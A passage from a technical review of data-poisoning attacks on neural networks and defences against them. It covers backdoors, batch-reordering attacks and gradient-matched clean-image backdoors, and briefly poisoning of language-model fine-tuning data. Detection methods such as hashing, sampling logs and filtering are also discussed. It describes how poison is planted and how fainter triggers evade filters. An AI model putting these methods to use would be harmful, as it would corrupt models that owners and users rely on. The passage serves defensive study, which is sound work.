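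This helps an owner who has a trusted set of images, but it doesn't hold for every trigger. Truong and colleagues found that retraining sometimes failed against whole-image triggers when the pattern was strong enough, and the density-aware backdoor of Wang, Li and Wong survived fine-tuning far better than competing attacks. The networks here also began with ImageNet features, which could make it easier for clean retraining to restore good behaviour than in a network trained from scratch on poisoned data.

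Clean images can erase a backdoor even though they don't contain the trigger, probably because a deep network uses the same weights for the trigger and for ordinary shapes. Retraining adjusts these weights for the shapes, which also changes the response to the trigger. This would also explain why the result depends on the network and the trigger. In a linear classifier whose trigger pixel is dark in every clean image, clean images couldn't erase the backdoor. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step, still could, but too slowly to explain a collapse within a few epochs. With the values in Pawlak's experiment (a learning rate of 0.1, a decay of 0.0005 and batches of 128), an unused weight loses about 2% of its size per epoch and takes about 35 epochs to halve.

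### How a network learns a backdoor

Networks learn triggers quickly, which gives early poisoning an advantage even if later clean training tends to erase the backdoor. *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, a 2021 paper on training safely with poisoned data, tracked the loss on individual images and found that it falls faster for backdoored images than for clean ones. A square that always appears with one label is a simpler pattern than any that distinguishes cats from dogs.

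*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* points out that this earlier finding concerns mainly the start of training and doesn't separate one kind of trigger from another. The 2025 study instead tracks mutual information between the input image $X$ and the activity $T$ in the network's last hidden layer:

$$I(X;T) = \sum_{x,t} p(x,t) \log \frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}$$

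A high value means that the layer retains much of what distinguishes the images from one another. In an ordinary network, almost every image produces its own slightly different activity, so the true value would never change. The researchers therefore added random noise inside the network so that small differences no longer distinguish images and the value can change. They trained for 120 epochs on CIFAR-10, with 10% poison for most attacks.

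During clean learning the measure rises as the network picks up features, then falls as it discards details that don't help with the labels. Backdoored images follow different paths depending on the trigger:

- With the small patch from BadNets, the poisoned images form a separate cluster within the first epochs. The cluster later splits into smaller groups, probably because the network also learns which object each picture shows.
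- With a blended picture, the poisoned images quickly form a tight cluster and the network then discards nearly everything except the trigger.
- With a warping trigger, poisoned and clean images stay mixed at first. They separate only later, when the network is discarding details.
- In a clean-label attack that combines a patch with adversarial changes, the poisoned images start out scattered and gradually merge with the target class.

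This suggests that brief access to the data at the start of training could be enough to implant a patch trigger, while a warping trigger might need poison in later epochs. The experiment can't confirm this because the poison stayed in the data throughout training. The clusters also come from t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to a picture and can make groups look more separate than they are. At 1% poison, the network discarded nearly all other information about blended and warped images even sooner, so these paths also depend on the poisoning rate.

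A network that already has good features can resist a backdoor for longer. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) studied semi-supervised learning, where most training images have no label. It compared two networks on CIFAR-10 with the same 100 poisoned images, one starting from random weights and the other pretrained on clean ImageNet data. The pretrained network was much less vulnerable, especially during the first 100,000 steps. The paper suggests that natural features and the trigger compete early in training, and that a network has trouble learning the trigger once it has learned the natural features. Truong and colleagues still managed to plant backdoors in pretrained networks, with a success rate of 97% in one setting.

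Souly and colleagues tested how the position of poisoned samples in fine-tuning data affects language models. Poison at the end worked well with 100 or more samples when the learning rate was constant, but much less well when the learning rate fell steadily. Their appendix is inconsistent about poison at the start. According to the text, 20 samples were enough at the start but not at the end, whereas according to a figure caption, poison at the start was mostly ineffective.

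A backdoor attacker who can write to the stored images between epochs may not have to choose between poisoning early and poisoning late. The altered images persist, so the network can learn the trigger early and keep training on it. Timing does constrain an attacker who restores the original images before losing access partway through training, or who gains access only when training is nearly over. Attackers who only reorder clean batches face a similar choice.

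## Attacks that use the order of training batches

An attacker can damage a network without altering any image, by choosing which images the training program uses at each step. Training normally uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which draws batches at random. Each batch's gradient depends on the weights left by earlier batches, so training on the same batches in a different order produces a different network.

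### Why the order matters

Two steps are enough to show the effect. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two batches at the starting weights $w_1$, and let $H_2$ be the matrix that describes how the second batch's gradient changes as the weights move. The first step moves the weights by $-\eta g_1$. By the time the program reaches the second batch, that batch's gradient is therefore about $g_2 - \eta H_2 g_1$, and the two steps together give

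$$w_3 \approx w_1 - \eta (g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2 g_1$$

If the batches swap places, the last term becomes $\eta^2 H_1 g_2$, while the rest stays the same. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, give the general form for $N$ batches:

$$w_{N+1} = w_1 - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \eta^2 \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{k<j} H_j\, g_k + O(N^3\eta^3)$$

The double sum is the first term that depends on the order. Take a network with one weight that starts at 0, a batch with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$ and another with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w+1)^2$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight ends at −0.01 if the batches are used in that order and at +0.01 if they are swapped. The two updates nearly cancel, but the later one is slightly larger. At a learning rate of 0.01 the gap is 100 times smaller, because the term contains $\eta^2$. Consistent with this, *Learning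 to Shuffle* (2026) found in experiments that different ways of shuffling the data gave almost identical results when the learning rate was very small.

Order has a large effect on training even without an attacker. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) split each epoch's total gradient into a part due to the examples and a part due to their order. With random shuffling, the part due to order was about 2.8 times as large as the part due to the examples. Random orders push the weights in different directions, so their effects cancel over many epochs, but an attacker who picks the order can make them add up.

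The formula explains the principle but can't predict the damage from a whole epoch. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has 1,563 steps with batches of 32, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the terms the formula leaves out are no longer small.

The weakness also appears in models much simpler than deep networks. Shumailov and colleagues fitted a straight line to noisy points, using one point per step and ordering the points by their current error. The line's two parameters kept swinging around the right values. Batches of four points damped the swings enough for the fit to succeed.

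### Reordering, reshuffling and replacing

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three attacks. *Reordering* changes the sequence of whole batches. *Reshuffling* moves images between batches but still uses each image once per epoch. *Replacing* repeats some images and leaves out others.

The attacker's code sits between the stored images and the network, for example in the file system, the disk or the software that fetches batches in advance. In the first epoch, it passes the batches on unchanged, records them, and trains a small substitute network on them. From the second epoch on, it ranks the recorded batches or images by the substitute's loss and supplies them in a chosen order, such as lowest loss first or alternately from both ends of the ranking. The attacker needs no access to the real network and no prior knowledge of the data. The substitute can be much weaker than the target network.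 On CIFAR-10, the substitute was LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, and the target was ResNet-18.

The table gives test accuracy with batches of 32. The ranges cover four ways of ordering the data.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.5% | 75.6% |
| Reordered, using batches recorded in epoch 1 | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% |
| Reordered, with new batches every epoch | 89.4–90.3% | 72.4–74.9% |
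| Reshuffled, using images recorded in epoch 1 | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| Reshuffled, with new samples every epoch | 10.6–35.2% | 56.6–62.4% |

The figures of 26 to 31% understate the damage from reshuffling. Shumailov and colleagues report each network's best epoch, and for these networks that was the first, when the attacker was only recording. In almost all later epochs the networks did little better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Shumailov and colleagues say the first epoch was also the best on CIFAR-100, but the training accuracies they report there are above 96%, far too high for a first epoch.

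The 12-point loss from reordering probably overstates the effect of order. A training program normally draws new batches in every epoch and gives each image a new random crop and rotation. In the main version of the attack, the network trained repeatedly on the batches from epoch 1, with the same crops and rotations. It reached more than 99% accuracy on its training images, as expected of a network that memorises a fixed set. The experiment has no control group that trained on the same recorded batches in random order, so the repetition alone might account for much of the loss. When the batches were new in every epoch, reordering lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.6 points at any of the three batch sizes, and a few networks did slightly better than their controls. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy by up to 3.2 points. Most of these differences are within the 1 to 3 points by which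 the vision results varied between runs.

Few owners fix their batches in advance. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) searched public code and found about 10,800 files that shuffle the data before dividing it into batches and 290 that divide it first. Shuffling first offers limited protection, though, because an attacker who can discard the real batches and replay recorded ones doesn't need the owner to make the mistake of dividing first.

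Reshuffling images between batches is more powerful than reordering whole batches because it changes what each batch contains. The average gradient of 32 random images varies only about 18% as much as the gradient of a single image, so random batches are similar and changing their order gives the attacker little influence. Sorting individual images produces some batches with only easy images and others with only hard ones. These batches don't represent the dataset, and each moves the weights in a different direction.

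A brief attack can also have a lasting effect. Shumailov and colleagues reordered the data only in epoch 10 and trained normally afterwards, but accuracy was still 3 points lower at epoch 100. This figure is uncertain because results varied between runs, and some of the effect may be due to the critical periods early in training that Achille and colleagues studied. The most harmful order in this test filled each batch with images of a single class, which an attacker can do using only the labels.

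A 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues used full access to the network but had much less effect. Besides the synthetic images described earlier, they tested an attack that only chose which MNIST images came first. For each position, they tried every unused image from a pool of 5,000 and kept the one that most lowered the sum of the weights in one layer, to try to switch off ReLU units. Choosing 100 images this way takes about 495,000 trial runs, and accuracy after five epochs was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% for clean training. Choosing 20 images lowered accuracy by 0.54 points, and choosing 50 lowered it by 0.26. Each condition was run only once, so the differences may be mostly chance. The attack also controlled only 100 of 60,000 positions, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who sorts every epoch.

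### A backdoor from clean images

Replacing images makes it possible to plant a backdoor without ever training on a triggered image. In plain SGD, a batch affects the weights only through its average gradient, so two batches with the same average gradient have the same effect. The attacker calculates the gradient that a batch $\hat X$ of triggered and relabelled images would produce, then looks for a batch $X$ of ordinary images that comes close to it:

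$$\min_{X \subset D}\; \left\| \nabla_w L(\hat X; w) - \nabla_w L(X; w) \right\|^2$$

Shumailov and colleagues drew 300 random batches and kept the best match. An exact gradient match is usually impossible because the gradients of 50,000 images span at most 50,000 directions, while VGG16, the network they attacked, has millions of weights. The attack therefore relies on an approximate match being good enough.

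They trained VGG16 on clean CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs before supplying the chosen batches. Most networks picked up the backdoor after three to five of these. One trigger was a flag-like pattern over the whole image and the other was a set of white lines across the top. The table gives the share of triggered test images that the network assigned to the target class:

| Training | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
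|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 10.9% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Triggered images in the training data | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Clean images, flag, with access to the network | 91.0% | 77.1% | 69.5% |
| Clean images, flag, without access | 56.3% | 48.8% | 68.1% |
| Clean images, lines, with access | 33.9% | 25.0% | 21.8% |
| Clean images, lines, without access | 17.6% | 16.6% | 16.2% |

This measure includes test images that already belong to the target class, so even a network with no backdoor scores about 10%.

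Shumailov and colleagues summarise the results as 91% with access to the network and 68% without, but these are the best figures for the flag at two different batch sizes. Access made a difference of 35 points with batches of 32 and almost none with batches of 128. Success also varied widely between target classes, with standard deviations of 13 and 19 points for the 91% and 68% figures. The white lines worked poorly throughout, so the method can't yet plant every trigger an attacker might choose. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 79.6% with ordinary training to 78.5% with the flag and batches of 32.

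Later clean training could erase such a backdoor unless the attacker kept supplying chosen batches. It erased many of the patch triggers that Truong and colleagues tested.

### A quiet phase before one harmful step

Pang and colleagues designed an attack that begins with a quiet phase, during which accuracy stays close to normal, and ends with one batch that does the damage in a single update. They call this last batch the "trigger batch", but it is unrelated to a backdoor trigger. The damage happens during training and affects ordinary test images.

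Let $g_{\text{val}}$ be the gradient of the loss on a set of clean validation images and $g_{\text{final}}$ the gradient of the final batch. A step on the final batch changes the validation loss $L_{\text{val}}$ as follows:

$$L_{\text{val}}(w - \eta\, g_{\text{final}}) \approx L_{\text{val}}(w) - \eta\; g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_{\text{final}}$$

In a healthy network the two gradients point in similar directions, so the product is positive and the loss falls. The quiet phase moves the weights to a place where the product is strongly negative. Each quiet update tries to follow the direction

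$$g_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\, \nabla_w \left( g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_{\text{final}} \right)$$

A step against the first part keeps accuracy up, and a step against the second lowers the product. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

In the best-known result, a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs and then went through 1,000 quiet updates. A single step on the final batch then lowered its accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%, even though that batch was clean. A simpler attack that skipped the quiet phase and poisoned one batch lowered accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

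This comparison is less striking than it looks, partly because the quiet attack had altered 1,000 updates before the last step, while the simple attack altered one. The attacker in this experiment also had more control than someone who can only change images. It changed the gradients directly, within a limit on their size, as a dishonest participant in federated learning could.

Pang and colleagues tested that case too. Their attacker changed each pixel by at most a tenth of its range, and the final step lowered accuracy by 3 to 12 points, compared with 1 to 3 points for a poisoned batch without a quiet phase. The largest drop came with a momentum setting of 1.1 instead of the usual 0.9, which an attacker could arrange only by controlling the optimiser as well as the images. Without that change, the largest drop was 11 points. The quiet phase itself lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points, so an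 owner who watched accuracy closely might have become suspicious.

*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested the image version separately and found it more damaging and easier to detect. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 started at 86.3%, fell to 75.7% in the supposedly quiet phase, and fell to 50.4% after the final batch. The quiet phase lasted only one batch before the loss crossed the monitoring threshold. When the owner used gradient clipping, a common precaution that limits the size of each gradient, the final batch lowered accuracy by 4.6 points instead of 25.3.

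In all these experiments, the attacker needs access to the current weights at every step, a set of clean validation images, each incoming batch before the network trains on it, and the contents of the final batch. The substitute network that Shumailov and colleagues used for reshuffling is easier to obtain than this information.

### Adaptive and fixed schedules

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes static attackers, who alter the data once before training, from dynamic ones, who watch the learning process and choose each new piece of poisoned data in response. The attack of Al-qudah and colleagues falls between the two, because it is repeated after every epoch but does not depend on the network's state.

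| Attack | Knowledge needed | What changes | Visible signs | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random corruption between epochs | Nothing about the network | 5–20% of the stored images per round | Altered images in the store, and often a rising loss | Iris F-score down 1–2 points on average, top probability down by up to 25% |
| Reordering batches | Losses from a substitute network | The order of batches | High training accuracy, lower test accuracy | About 12 points on CIFAR-10 with recorded batches, under 2 with new ones |
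| Reshuffling images | Losses from a substitute network | The contents of batches | Accuracy collapses | Near chance on CIFAR-10 |
| Quiet phase, altered images | Current weights, validation images and coming batches | Up to all the images in each batch, slightly | A small drop in accuracy, then a sudden one | 3–12 points in the last step |
| Quiet phase, altered gradients | The same | The updates themselves | Almost none before the last step | 54 points in the last step |

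The damage figures come from different tasks, so the attacks can't be ranked precisely. The large differences may arise because the effects of random corruption mostly cancel out, while an attacker who can read the weights or estimate the losses can cause weight updates that reinforce each other and time them for when the network is most sensitive. A schedule fixed in advance, such as "20% after every epoch", sets the timing of the poison without using this information.

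Zhu and colleagues provide direct evidence that poison can be specific to one state of a network. They took images that an attacker had altered to affect the current network and fed them to a saved earlier version. The alterations changed the earlier version's outputs less. Poison prepared before training and released at a set time would probably be weaker for the same reason, because the network would by then be in a different state than the attacker had planned for.

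Still, some fixed orders do serious harm. An attacker needs no information about the network to sort batches by class, and this order did the most damage in the one-epoch test. But like the adaptive attacks, it requires control over individual steps, which the iris attacker also lacks. That attacker can overwrite stored images between epochs, but the training program normally shuffles them into random batches afterwards, which would undo any rearrangement.

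A replay experiment could separate the benefit of knowing the network's state from that of controlling each training step. The attacker would record every altered batch from one successful attack, then feed the same batches in the same order to a second network with different starting weights. The batches would have been chosen in response to the first network's state only, so if the attack harmed the second network much less, the difference would measure what the attacker gained from observing the first.

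### Protecting the order

An owner can make the order harder to predict or manipulate. Computers generate "random" batches from a starting number called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed and the program can work out the whole sequence. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examined how common machine-learning software chooses seeds. PyTorch usually gets them from the operating system's source of randomness, but Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default. A known seed would help an attacker who must plan for a particular final batch. Controlling the seed is less useful to an attacker who wants the images sorted, because almost no random order resembles a sorted one.

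Prabhu and colleagues built a tool called RNGGuard that replaces insecure random functions in PyTorch. It protects the random draw that sets the order of the batches, but malicious code in the disk or in the software that fetches the data could still rearrange them after the draw.

A stronger approach is to check that the network trained on the batches that were drawn. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes that a trainer use a certified random order, which an inspector can later compare with saved stages of the training run. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses cryptography to prove that nobody manipulated the selection of batches. It also notes that if the dataset contains images whose gradients imitate those of other images, a random batch that includes them can still produce a forged update. An attacker who can both add and reorder images could exploit this.

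Another option is to repeat parts of the training elsewhere. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, had several servers repeat the same stretch of training and compared the resulting networks. When half the servers were malicious and each planted its own backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious servers. Jia and colleagues argue that a backdoor made from reordered clean images would stand out too, because its updates would differ from those of randomly drawn batches. That is plausible for the clean-data backdoor, whose chosen batches have to imitate triggered ones, but all eight attacks in their image experiments used triggered images.

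Bose and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the harm that any dynamic attacker can do. They tested it on linear classifiers that separate two classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, with 1 to 5% of the data poisoned, and the harm from every attack they tried stayed below the limit. The calculation doesn't yet extend to deep networks. It also assumes that each incoming example has a small fixed chance of being poisoned and is otherwise a random clean one, which isn't true when the attacker controls the order.

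## What a defender can see

An attack that doesn't show in one record of a training run can be obvious in another. Al-qudah and colleagues judge how stealthy their attack is by its running time and the F-score, so their claim of stealth applies only to an owner who checks nothing else. Someone who watches the loss, logs the network's confidence or compares the stored images with the originals has a much better chance of noticing the attack.

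### The training loss

Al-qudah and colleagues measure effectiveness by the average loss change, in which all but the first and last losses cancel:

$$\frac{(L_2 - L_1) + (L_3 - L_2) + \dots + (L_T - L_{T-1})}{T-1} = \frac{L_T - L_1}{T-1}$$

This is a telescoping sum, so only the first and last of the ten losses in each run affect the result. A loss that starts at 2, swings between 1 and 3 for eight epochs and ends at 2 scores zero, the same as a loss that never changes. Al-qudah and colleagues read a positive value as a sign of "noisy and unstable training", but the measure can't detect noise between the first and last epochs. Averaging the absolute changes would have detected it. Their printed formula also starts one step earlier, which would require a loss for epoch 0. If that means the untrained network's loss, the first value is different, but the result still depends on only two values.

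In the runs with a positive value, which were those poisoned after every epoch at a rate of 10% or more, training therefore ended with a higher loss than it began with. Training programs commonly print the loss after each epoch, and most people first check that it is falling, so the rise that shows the attack is working is also a warning sign. After a single round of poisoning the loss still falls, so an owner with no clean run for comparison would have little reason to worry, but a single round also lowers confidence much less.

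With whole-image replacement, an attacker can hardly avoid raising the training loss. Suppose each replacement is a separate random draw and the network doesn't memorise the copies. The lowest average loss it can reach on the stored images is then the entropy of their labels,

$$-\pi_{\text{true}} \ln \pi_{\text{true}} - (K-1)\, \pi_{\text{other}} \ln \pi_{\text{other}}$$

where the two proportions are those from the calculation of confidence under label noise. For 48 people, the last epoch gives:

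| Setting | Lowest average training loss |
|---|---|
| 20%, once | 1.25 |
| 5%, every epoch | 2.05 |
| 10%, every epoch | 2.98 |
| 20%, every epoch | 3.69 |
| Guessing blindly | 3.87 |

A first-epoch loss between 1.25 and 2.98 would fit the reported signs. This calculation doesn't explain the positive values that the patches also produced, since many patched images probably kept a recognisable eye.

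### Accuracy and confidence

According to the NIST (2025) taxonomy, owners can usually detect indiscriminate poisoning from standard measures such as accuracy and the F-score, because it lowers them a lot. The iris attack lowered the F-score by only 1.2 to 1.9% on average. Al-qudah and colleagues call this stealth, but the small drop equally shows that the attack did little damage.

The drop in F-score is so small that an owner who checks only that score might not notice the attack. But it also means the network still names the right person almost as often as before, so it helps the attacker only if the attack also did harm that the F-score doesn't measure. The only candidate for such harm is lower confidence, which matters if the deployed system rejects answers below a fixed threshold, but nobody has tested this.

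An owner can sometimes notice even a drop this small. If the clean network got 98% of the 4,800 test images right and the poisoned one 96.5%, errors would rise from 96 to 168. An owner with a clean run of the same network would probably notice the difference. Someone training it for the first time would have no clean run to compare with, and 96.5% accuracy looks fine.

Comparing training accuracy with validation accuracy would reveal more. In the last epoch of the harshest run, a network that always names the person in the picture would match only about 15% of the stored labels, because the rest are wrong. On clean validation images, it could be right more than 95% of the time. Overfitting normally makes training accuracy the higher of the two. Augmentation can make it the lower, but anyone who sees a gap of 80 points should look at the images.

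Few owners log average confidence, although it takes only one extra line of code. An average top probability of 0.70 is unusually low for a network that is right 96% of the time. Such low confidence is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack, because some legitimate settings have a similar effect. Label smoothing, for example, trains a network towards less extreme probabilities.

Running time is the weakest clue. Poisoning added at most 63 seconds, measured on Google Colab, a shared cloud service where speed can vary from one run to the next. An attacker who prepares the poison beforehand adds no time to the owner's run.

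### Poison that leaves the curves alone

Targeted poisoning can leave both accuracy curves looking normal because it needs to change only one prediction. The classic demonstration is *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), in which an attacker slightly recolours and alters some training images of dogs, without changing their labels, so that the network classifies one particular photograph of a bird as a dog.

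To find the alterations, the attacker simulates two steps of training on the poisoned images, measures how far the resulting network is from classifying the bird as a dog, and adjusts the pixels to bring it closer. The attacker averages this over 24 networks at different stages of training. Poison made with only one network didn't work, because it suited only that network at that epoch. Averaging lets an attacker prepare poison in advance without knowing the state of the owner's network.

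Huang and colleagues then trained 72 networks on clean CIFAR-10 data, 72 with 0.5% poison and 72 with 5%. The accuracy curves of the three groups were indistinguishable, with training accuracy approaching 100% after about 50 epochs and validation accuracy levelling off near 80%. The groups differed only in a score for the chosen bird, which is negative when the network calls the bird a dog. The score settled around 12 for clean networks, near 0 with 0.5% poison and around −6 with 5%. The owner can't plot this score over training without knowing which photograph the attacker chose. When Huang and colleagues aimed the same method at test images in general, the error rate rose by only a few percentage points.

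A more recent attack harms the network on all images, but only after deployment. He, Tian and colleagues, in *Deferred Poisoning*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference, describe an attacker who makes the network fragile. It should classify clean validation images normally and fail when the images contain a little noise. Near an image $x$, the loss after a small change $h$ is approximately

$$\ell(x+h) \approx \ell(x) + g \cdot h + \tfrac{1}{2}\, h^\top H h$$

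where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels and $H$, the Hessian matrix, describes the curvature. The loss on the clean image can be small while a large $H$ makes it climb steeply nearby.

The attacker needs the whole training set but not the owner's network, and works in two alternating stages:

1. Train a substitute network on both the clean images and their altered copies.
2. Hold that network fixed and adjust the alterations to keep the loss low while making the curvature large.

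Calculating the full Hessian took about 8 seconds. He and colleagues instead calculate only its product with a single direction and maximise the length of the result, which takes about 0.008 seconds. Each pixel value changes by at most 3 of 255 brightness levels.

On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ResNet-18 reached 72% accuracy with or without the poison. The smallest change that could fool it, relative to the size of the image, fell from 0.28% to 0.09% under one standard evasion attack. The CIFAR-10 results are less stealthy:

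| Network | Clean training, clean images | Clean training, noisy images | Poisoned training, clean images | Poisoned training, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 89% | 80% | 75% | 45% |
| ResNet-18 | 81% | 60% | 76% | 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 78% | 63% | 73% | 37% |

Poisoning barely changed accuracy on TinyImageNet but lowered VGG16's by 14 points, although He and colleagues describe the accuracies of clean and poisoned networks as almost the same. In their comparison, five backdoor attacks on the same network lowered its accuracy by 2 to 6 points. The poisoned VGG16 is also more sensitive to noise, which lowers its accuracy by 30 points, compared with 9 for the clean one. An owner can check for this sensitivity by adding noise to the validation images and testing again.

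The table sets these attacks beside the earlier ones. Where no experiment reports a value, the entry says what the design implies.

| Attack | Training curve | Validation accuracy | Confidence | Stored images | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random corruption after every epoch | Loss ends higher than it began at 10% or more | Down 1–2 points on average | Down by up to 25% | Up to 87% altered | Unusually low confidence |
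| Random corruption once | Loss falls slowly | Probably close to normal | Slightly lower | 5–20% altered | Few signs |
| Backdoor | Close to normal | Close to normal | Probably normal | Some carry a pattern, often with a wrong label | Obeys the trigger |
| MetaPoison | Normal | Normal | Probably normal | A small share altered faintly | Gets one chosen image wrong |
| Deferred poisoning | Probably normal | From unchanged to 14 points lower | Unknown | Faint changes throughout | Fails under mild noise |
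| Reshuffled batches | Probably erratic | Collapses | Unknown | Unaltered | Plainly inaccurate |

### Comparing the images with a trusted copy

The most direct defense against an attacker who overwrites stored images is to check whether the images have changed. A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing one pixel changes the fingerprint. The owner records a fingerprint for each image and label before training and keeps the list where the training program can't write to it. Between epochs, the owner recalculates the fingerprints and compares them with the list.

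The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends hashes and checksums for data in storage and in transit, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). A defender could easily extend this to data in the program's memory, but would have to check the copy from before augmentation, because augmentation legitimately changes images.

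The iris attack would be easy to catch this way. At its lowest rate, one round alters 5% of the images, and the chance that 100 randomly chosen images are all intact is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Catching a sparse backdoor reliably requires checking every image. If an attacker has altered 20 of 50,000 images, as in one of the Checkerboard experiments, a random sample of 100 has only about a 4% chance of including an altered one.

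Hashing cannot detect images that were already poisoned when the owner recorded the fingerprints. Malicious code in the training program could also evade detection by restoring the original images just before a check or tampering with the check itself, so a separate process should do the comparison.

The owner can also discard the working copy after each epoch and reload it from storage that the training program can only read. Alterations then can't accumulate, so at a 20% rate the exposure share drops from 55% to 18%, as it would if the attacker restored the images between rounds. If the attacker can't write to the copy between loading and use, the share is zero. Reloading slows training on large datasets and doesn't help against malicious augmentation code, which alters images after they leave storage. Al-qudah and colleagues tested no defences, so these figures are calculated from how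 the attack works and still need to be tested by experiment.

### Checking the order

Fingerprints can't reveal an attack that only reorders the data, because every image is intact. The owner has to check how images are sampled during training instead, and three simple records would be enough to detect most published versions of the attack.

- The number of times each image appears per epoch. Ordinary shuffling uses every image once, so replayed or omitted images stand out.
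- The mix of classes in each batch. A random batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images contains about 3 from each class, give or take 2. A batch with 32 cats is not an accident.
- The average loss of each batch and its position in the epoch. Sorting by loss produces a steady rise or a regular zigzag.

The backdoor that Shumailov and colleagues built from clean images is harder to catch by looking at single batches, because the attacker picks the best of 300 random batches and the chosen batch looks ordinary. But choosing batches this way uses some images too often and others not at all, which the first record would show. These checks work only if the owner logs what actually reached the network, because malicious code between the log and the network could supply different images.

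### What timestamps can and can't do

Limiting poison by time instead of quantity is an attractive idea when an attacker can add unlimited data but only for a while. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, give every training example a birth date $t$, the moment when it became available for collection. They then measure an attack by two numbers:

$$\text{earliness} = t_{\text{end}} - t_{\min} + 1, \qquad \text{duration} = t_{\max} - t_{\min} + 1$$

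Here $t_{\text{end}}$ is when collection ends, and $t_{\min}$ and $t_{\max}$ are the earliest and latest birth dates among the examples that the attacker inserted or removed. If collection ends in month 12 and those examples date from months 9 to 11, the earliness is 4 months and the duration is 3 months.

Wang and Feizi's defence trains a separate classifier on each month's data and takes a vote among the latest 24. An attack that began nine months ago can have affected at most nine of them. If 12 of the other 15 vote for the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than two of their votes, the attacker can't change the result, however much poison those nine months contain. Wang and Feizi tested this on about 192,000 news headlines in 41 categories. For a sizable share of the test headlines, they could guarantee that the answer wouldn't be changed by attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months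 earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The test used text rather than images, and accuracy was low even without the voting, at about 54%.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't set birth dates directly. That is reasonable for someone who submits headlines to a news site, but not for someone who can alter old records in place. A photograph from April 2009 keeps its date when somebody overwrites its pixels today. The formulas treat this as removing an old example and inserting another with the same date. An attacker who was active for one afternoon can therefore have an earliness and duration that span the collection's whole history, and the guarantee then gives no protection.

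The voting could still help because Wang and Feizi reuse the classifiers from earlier months, so an attacker who corrupts images during this month's training run spoils one vote in 24. That protection is lost if the owner retrains all the classifiers from the altered store.

### Filtering out poisoned images

An owner without a trusted copy has to judge the images directly. NIST observes that filtering works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data and less well when the attack is stealthy, so attackers have to balance success against the risk of detection.

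Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, present a recent filter for backdoors. The owner trains a preliminary network on the suspect data, adds random noise to each image a few times and measures how much the predicted probabilities move:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \max_k \left| P_k(x) - P_k(x + \epsilon_j) \right|$$

where the $\epsilon_j$ are $J$ separate samples of noise. A trigger usually holds the prediction in place, so poisoned images get low scores. The owner calculates the same score for a small set of trusted clean images, typically 100, and rejects any suspect image that scores below the lowest 5% or so of them.

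Lin and colleagues compared RPP with 12 other defences against ten backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, making one class larger than the other nine. When that class was twice as large as the others, RPP found between 86.7% and 96.7% of the poisoned images, depending on the attack. When it was 100 times as large, RPP found between 52.2% and 100%. At that ratio, several older methods found few or none of the poisoned images for most attacks, because they rely on statistics for whole classes, which become unreliable when a class has few images.

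RPP also rejects many clean images. In theory the false-positive rate should stay below about 6%, but with the mildly unequal classes it ranged from 3.2% to 24.7%. One likely reason is that the preliminary network trained on the suspect images but not on the trusted ones. Images a network has trained on tend to be more stable under noise, so clean suspects would score lower than the trusted set and look like poison.

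Suppose 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, and a filter removes 90% of the poisoned images but also 10% of the clean ones. The model's owner loses 4,950 clean images and still trains on 50 poisoned ones, which can be enough to implant a backdoor with some triggers.

An attacker who knows about the filter can evade it more often by using a fainter trigger. With 10% of the data poisoned this way, the detection rate was still 99.7% when the classes were equal in size, but fell to 46.5% when the largest was 200 times the size of the others. Lin and colleagues call their method certified because they prove a condition on the trigger's size that should guarantee detection. But the proof puts a lower limit on a poisoned image's score, while detection requires a low score, so the measured rates are better evidence than the certificate.

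This filter is poorly suited to the iris attack. The poisoning starts after the first epoch, so an owner who filters once before training would find only clean images. Randomly replaced pictures also have no trigger to stabilise them, so a filter that flags unusual stability would probably miss them. Looking for images whose loss stays high would make more sense.

### Testing the finished model

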